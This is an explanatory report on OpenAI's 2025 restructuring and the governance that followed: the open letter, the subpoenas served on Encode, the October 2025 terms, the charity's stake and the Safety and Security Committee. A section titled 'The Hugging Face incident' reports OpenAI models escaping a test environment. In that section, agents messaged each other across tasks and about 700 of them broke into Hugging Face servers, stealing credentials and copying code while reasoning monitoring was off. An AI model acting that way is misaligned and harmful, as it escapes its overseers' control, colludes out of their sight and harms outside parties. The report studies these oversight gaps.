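OpenAI had a better answer to the complaint that its board was weak. It said that since November 2023 it had appointed more independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a whistleblower hotline and created a committee on mission and strategy. Those changes might help the board notice problems sooner, but they would not give it more authority over the PBC.

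### The open letter of 4 August

By the summer OpenAI had still not published the details that would decide the argument. On 4 August Not For Private Gain's main authors publicly asked for them, together with the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities and labour groups. Encode (2025) announced more than 100 signatories. Hinton and Russell signed again, as did nine former OpenAI team members and Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023.

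They asked OpenAI seven questions, which covered:

1. its legal duty to put the charitable mission first;
2. whether the charity would lose power;
3. directors' possible financial conflicts of interest;
4. the caps on investors' profits;
5. the commercial use of AGI;
6. its commitment to the Charter;
7. the operating agreement between the charity and the company.

Calvin accused OpenAI of "playing a shell game with the keys to humanity's future". That was a little unfair, since OpenAI had by then told Bonta who would appoint the directors and had openly abandoned the caps. But in its May statements, OpenAI did not say whether the Charter would bind the PBC or who would own AGI. The operating agreement was still not public, so outsiders could not compare the charity's old powers with its new ones.

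That month, OpenAI's lawyers sent Encode and the Midas Project subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, and asked Encode whether Musk had been involved in the letter.

### What OpenAI demanded from Encode

OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. At least seven nonprofits received similar demands, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). OpenAI issued them as part of its case against Musk, whom it had accused of harassment in counterclaims.

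The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, transcribed all nine requests from a copy that OpenAI had released. Five were about links with Musk: whether he had helped to found Encode, given it money, communicated with it about OpenAI, or had a hand in its advocacy or the August letter. Two of these also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group. A sixth was about bids to buy OpenAI, such as Musk's $97.4 billion offer that February. The other three went much further. OpenAI wanted:

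- the names of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to it;
- all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Encode was lobbying at the time for SB 53, a California bill that required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and that protected whistleblowers. Calvin said nothing about the SB 53 request until Governor Newsom had signed the bill, because he did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from it. Then, on 10 October, he accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He wrote that it had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees while the legislature was still debating the bill.

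Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day. He wrote that Encode had been one of the first outside groups to support Musk in court, that it had not fully disclosed its funding, and that it was surprising for a safety group to take Musk's side. OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Kwon called subpoenas routine and said the deputy was working as a process server and had telephoned in advance. He later added that lawyers normally first ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. Ann O'Leary, one of the lawyers who had signed the May letter to Bonta, told The Decoder that the critics kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them".

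Kwon had a fair point that if Musk had secretly paid for the campaign, that would have been relevant to OpenAI's counterclaims. Even Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with the coalition, agreed that OpenAI could seek such evidence from outsiders if its requests were narrow and well founded. But a request for everything about SB 53 is neither narrow nor well founded. Encode's brief also doesn't explain why OpenAI subpoenaed other groups. Page pointed out that the Midas Project and two others had received subpoenas without filing a brief. All of these groups had campaigned against the restructuring.

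Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. But OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's AI code of practice. Goldman reported that Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements.

This does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee had covered such cases for 20 years and never seen a company behave like this, but he thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas burdened small groups. Lawyers who worked for free saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Tyler Johnston, head of the Midas Project, told Field that every insurer he approached afterwards refused to sell him legal cover.

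Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also objected. He wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He argued that OpenAI had a duty to all of humanity and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### Who funds Encode, and what the court decided

Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to him. OpenAI has produced no evidence to the contrary. Obsolete named one funder, the eBay founder's philanthropic organisation, the Omidyar Network, and disclosed that Lovely also had a position there. Page thought that OpenAI could have found its answer in the December brief, where Encode had declared that nobody else had paid for the filing. But that declaration did not cover who paid for the rest of Encode's work.

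Encode refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said OpenAI never answered Encode's formal objection, but Kwon described civil exchanges between the two sides' lawyers. In his account, Encode's counsel denied having some of the material and declined to provide the rest. By October the period for gathering evidence had closed, and Kwon wrote that the matter was over.

There is no known ruling on the Encode subpoenas. The closest is an August 2025 order in which a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from gathering further evidence about Musk's offer and any part Meta played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The judge had earlier allowed some of this but reconsidered after seeing how much OpenAI sought. The order undermined the request about bids for the company, but did not decide whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's donor list or its messages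 about SB 53.

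## The October 2025 terms and how they have worked since

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the Foundation controls through a special class of shares. OpenAI had agreed the terms with California the day before, in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's conditions, which are very similar.

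### What OpenAI agreed to

The most important term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". In the earlier example of a three-month delay, the directors can no longer weigh the $500 million in lost sales on investors' behalf. On other matters they balance the usual three interests, although the coalition had asked in May for the mission to come first in everything.

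The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the charity's board. It can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

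The charity's special Class N shares give it the powers that OpenAI had described to Bonta in May, including the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the charity's written approval to issue other shares with a vote in electing directors.

The attorneys general can now enforce specific promises as well as the charity's broad duties, and California can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the charity must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to any loss of control.

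According to Delaware's summary, the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But California's memorandum only requires the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". OpenAI could arguably comply by keeping the Charter on its website. The stop-and-assist commitment therefore remains a public promise, but it is no longer backed by the old operating agreement, which ranked it above profit.

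### Where the charity's power runs out

Other shareholders can also remove the PBC's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Calvin and three other coalition members pointed this out in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (November 2025). The charity received 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal and every share voted, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it.

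That is a high bar, but it depends on the charity keeping its shares. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the charity could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board through Class N. It would then have far less power to protect the directors it had appointed.

The overlap between the boards is a bigger problem. When the restructuring closed, every director of the charity except Kolter was also a director of the PBC, so the people who would have to dismiss the PBC's board for neglecting the mission were mostly its own members. The memorandum requires annual training on the directors' two sets of duties, but the PBC's compliance officer helps provide it.

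The coalition warned that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the charity's control becomes "effectively meaningless", except as protection against large shareholders. OpenAI may have wanted that protection anyway. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the charity similar powers to fend off a hostile bid from Musk.

The charity also lost any general right to govern AGI. It can still object on safety grounds and choose the PBC's directors, but it can no longer decide that AGI should not be a commercial product. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which used to exclude AGI, now include it. The coalition called this "a poignant loss", though it accepted that the old arrangement would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public.

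The table follows the protections that Encode had defended in its December brief and with the coalition.

| Protection | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| The charity controls the business | Yes, as manager | No | It appoints directors and has a veto on safety |
| The attorneys general can oversee the business through the charity | Yes | No | Partly, and they can enforce the new terms |
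| Investors' profits are capped | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Not required | Yes, but the PBC's board decides who is independent |
| The charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but outside the PBC's certificate |
| The board can cancel investors' equity for safety | Yes, according to Altman | Almost certainly not | Not in California's terms |

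### What the charity was paid

In January 2025 the charity's stake was reportedly going to be worth about $30 billion, which was 19% of OpenAI's most recent valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation the company was then seeking from investors. The final stake was 26%, worth $130 billion at a company valuation of $500 billion.

Much of that increase came from OpenAI's growth. At the $500 billion valuation, a stake of 9% to 19% would have been worth roughly $44 billion to $96 billion, so the larger percentage added between $34 billion and $86 billion.

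In return, the charity gave up its right to everything above the profit caps. Suppose the caps limited investors and staff to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but its 26% stake would bring it $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI paid out only $500 billion, the charity would have received very little under the caps (its direct stake was reportedly about 2% in 2023), whereas 26% would bring it $130 billion. The charity therefore gains from the exchange unless OpenAI makes the extraordinary profits that the caps were meant for. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot work out how much it would have to pay out before the charity lost by the exchange.

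A warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later, makes up some of the difference. The charity gets an undisclosed number of extra shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take average growth of almost 17% a year.

The coalition worried that the warrant rewards speed. If the shares have risen only ninefold after 15 years, it pays nothing, so a delay on safety grounds could cost the charity a large sum. The SSC's members are directors of that charity. They are not allowed to consider stockholders' interests, but the charity is itself a stockholder, and they could tell themselves that a richer charity serves the mission better.

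The incentive is probably weak for now. A three-month delay is only one-sixtieth of the period, and a disaster after a rushed launch could also sharply lower the share price. The incentive would be much stronger in the late 2030s if the shares were close to the target.

### Responses to the deal

Calvin and his co-signatories called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Both judgements are reasonable. The December plan would have left the charity a minority shareholder with no special say over safety. But nearly everything in the final terms is weaker than what the charity had before.

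Others rejected the deal outright. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, whom Not For Private Gain cited, called the deal "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

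Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. OpenAI emphasised the money, writing that the stake and the warrant made the charity likely to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success". That claim depends on the warrant, because Microsoft received 27%, slightly more than the charity.

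Altman said that a stock-market listing was "the most likely path" for OpenAI because of how much capital it would still need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion, which fits its argument that investors wanted ordinary shares, though nobody knows how much it could have raised without them.

On the legal text, the coalition's assessment is more convincing than Public Citizen's, because the directors' new duty and the SSC's veto do put the mission above profit on safety. Whether the charity is subordinate in practice depends on how its directors behave. The coalition named five things to watch over the following year:

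1. whether directors who sit on both boards keep their two roles apart;
2. whether the charity appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise;
3. whether it appoints a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC;
4. whether the SSC gets full-time staff and outside experts;
5. whether OpenAI tells the public more, including the warrant's terms and the scope of the SSC's powers.

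### What the Musk trial revealed

The 2026 trial did not settle whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, because the judge dismissed his claims as filed too late. There is no known ruling on an appeal. But the trial produced the best public evidence of how the new structure works.

Kolter testified that the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a review that Calvin and his Encode colleague Brian McGrail co-signed in September.

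This is encouraging, because a committee of part-time directors might easily have approved everything. But the public does not know why or when the committee asked for the delays. The lack of pushback might mean that the company respects the committee, or that neither delay hurt the company much.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. Asked whether the charity had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is a fair answer about research, but an odd description of a charity whose committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model.

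### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence of events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

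About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. It later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

The SSC's power to halt a release did not help here, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The SSC also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better containment, but only if it knew about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee the investigation.

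The September review listed OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues, partly because of this incident. The incident is weak evidence of noncompliance, since carelessness does not show that anyone put profit first, and there is no public evidence that the directors made these decisions. It suggests a different gap in the terms, because the rule binds the PBC's directors and the SSC's members, but employees make most safety decisions before any director hears about them.

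OpenAI has been more cautious since. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September the company withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that by November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools. The SSC could have ordered either step, but there is no public evidence that it did.

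*OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 website critical of OpenAI, reports that California is investigating the incident. EyesOnOpenAI probably produced the site, since it uses the same file host as the coalition's letter to the federal securities regulator. Some of the site's claims are open to question. For example, it says OpenAI closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

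### Who runs the Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation made its clearest progress on the second indicator. On 9 September 2026, it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so two of the foundation's 11 directors now serve only the foundation.

Both states had required a second such director within a year. California's wording is slightly awkward for OpenAI. It refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which, read literally, might have required an existing director to leave the PBC's board. Delaware's summary omits the word "current", and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

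Two other new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. By the September review's count, before Christiano joined, six of the charity's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. These ties make the first indicator harder to satisfy, though they don't prove that any director has neglected the mission. OpenAI has published little about how directors handle their two roles.

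The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September. It had hired people to lead its grantmaking, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba for AI resilience and Jacob Trefethen for health and science.

The coalition found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time for the SSC. If nobody did, the charity cannot easily blame the PBC, because the memorandum requires the PBC to provide the staff and resources the charity reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonably needed, the charity's board decides.

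### The money and the public record

The Foundation's wealth has grown much faster than its spending. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year.

In March 2026 the Foundation said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. If all the shares sold in that month's fundraising were new, its stake was by then worth roughly $190 billion. A private foundation of that size would have to spend about 5%, or $9.5 billion, a year, though the Foundation is not legally a private foundation. The new shares would also have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, so the other shareholders would need about 86% of their votes to remove a director against its wishes, down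 from 90%.

The filing includes $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. These are probably the warrant, and if so, the public now has an estimate of its value. That estimate does not show how many shares the charity would receive.

The September review shows how little outsiders can check about OpenAI's compliance. It found OpenAI clearly compliant with five of the 20 commitments it examined, and presumed compliance with eight more because it had no evidence of a breach. OpenAI had not published the resolution that defines the SSC's powers or explained how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. Its first annual report on the mission was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

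OpenAI has been more open about its models. In August it published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident. In November it let four outside groups, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research, begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Checking the conduct of the charity's directors is left to the attorneys general.
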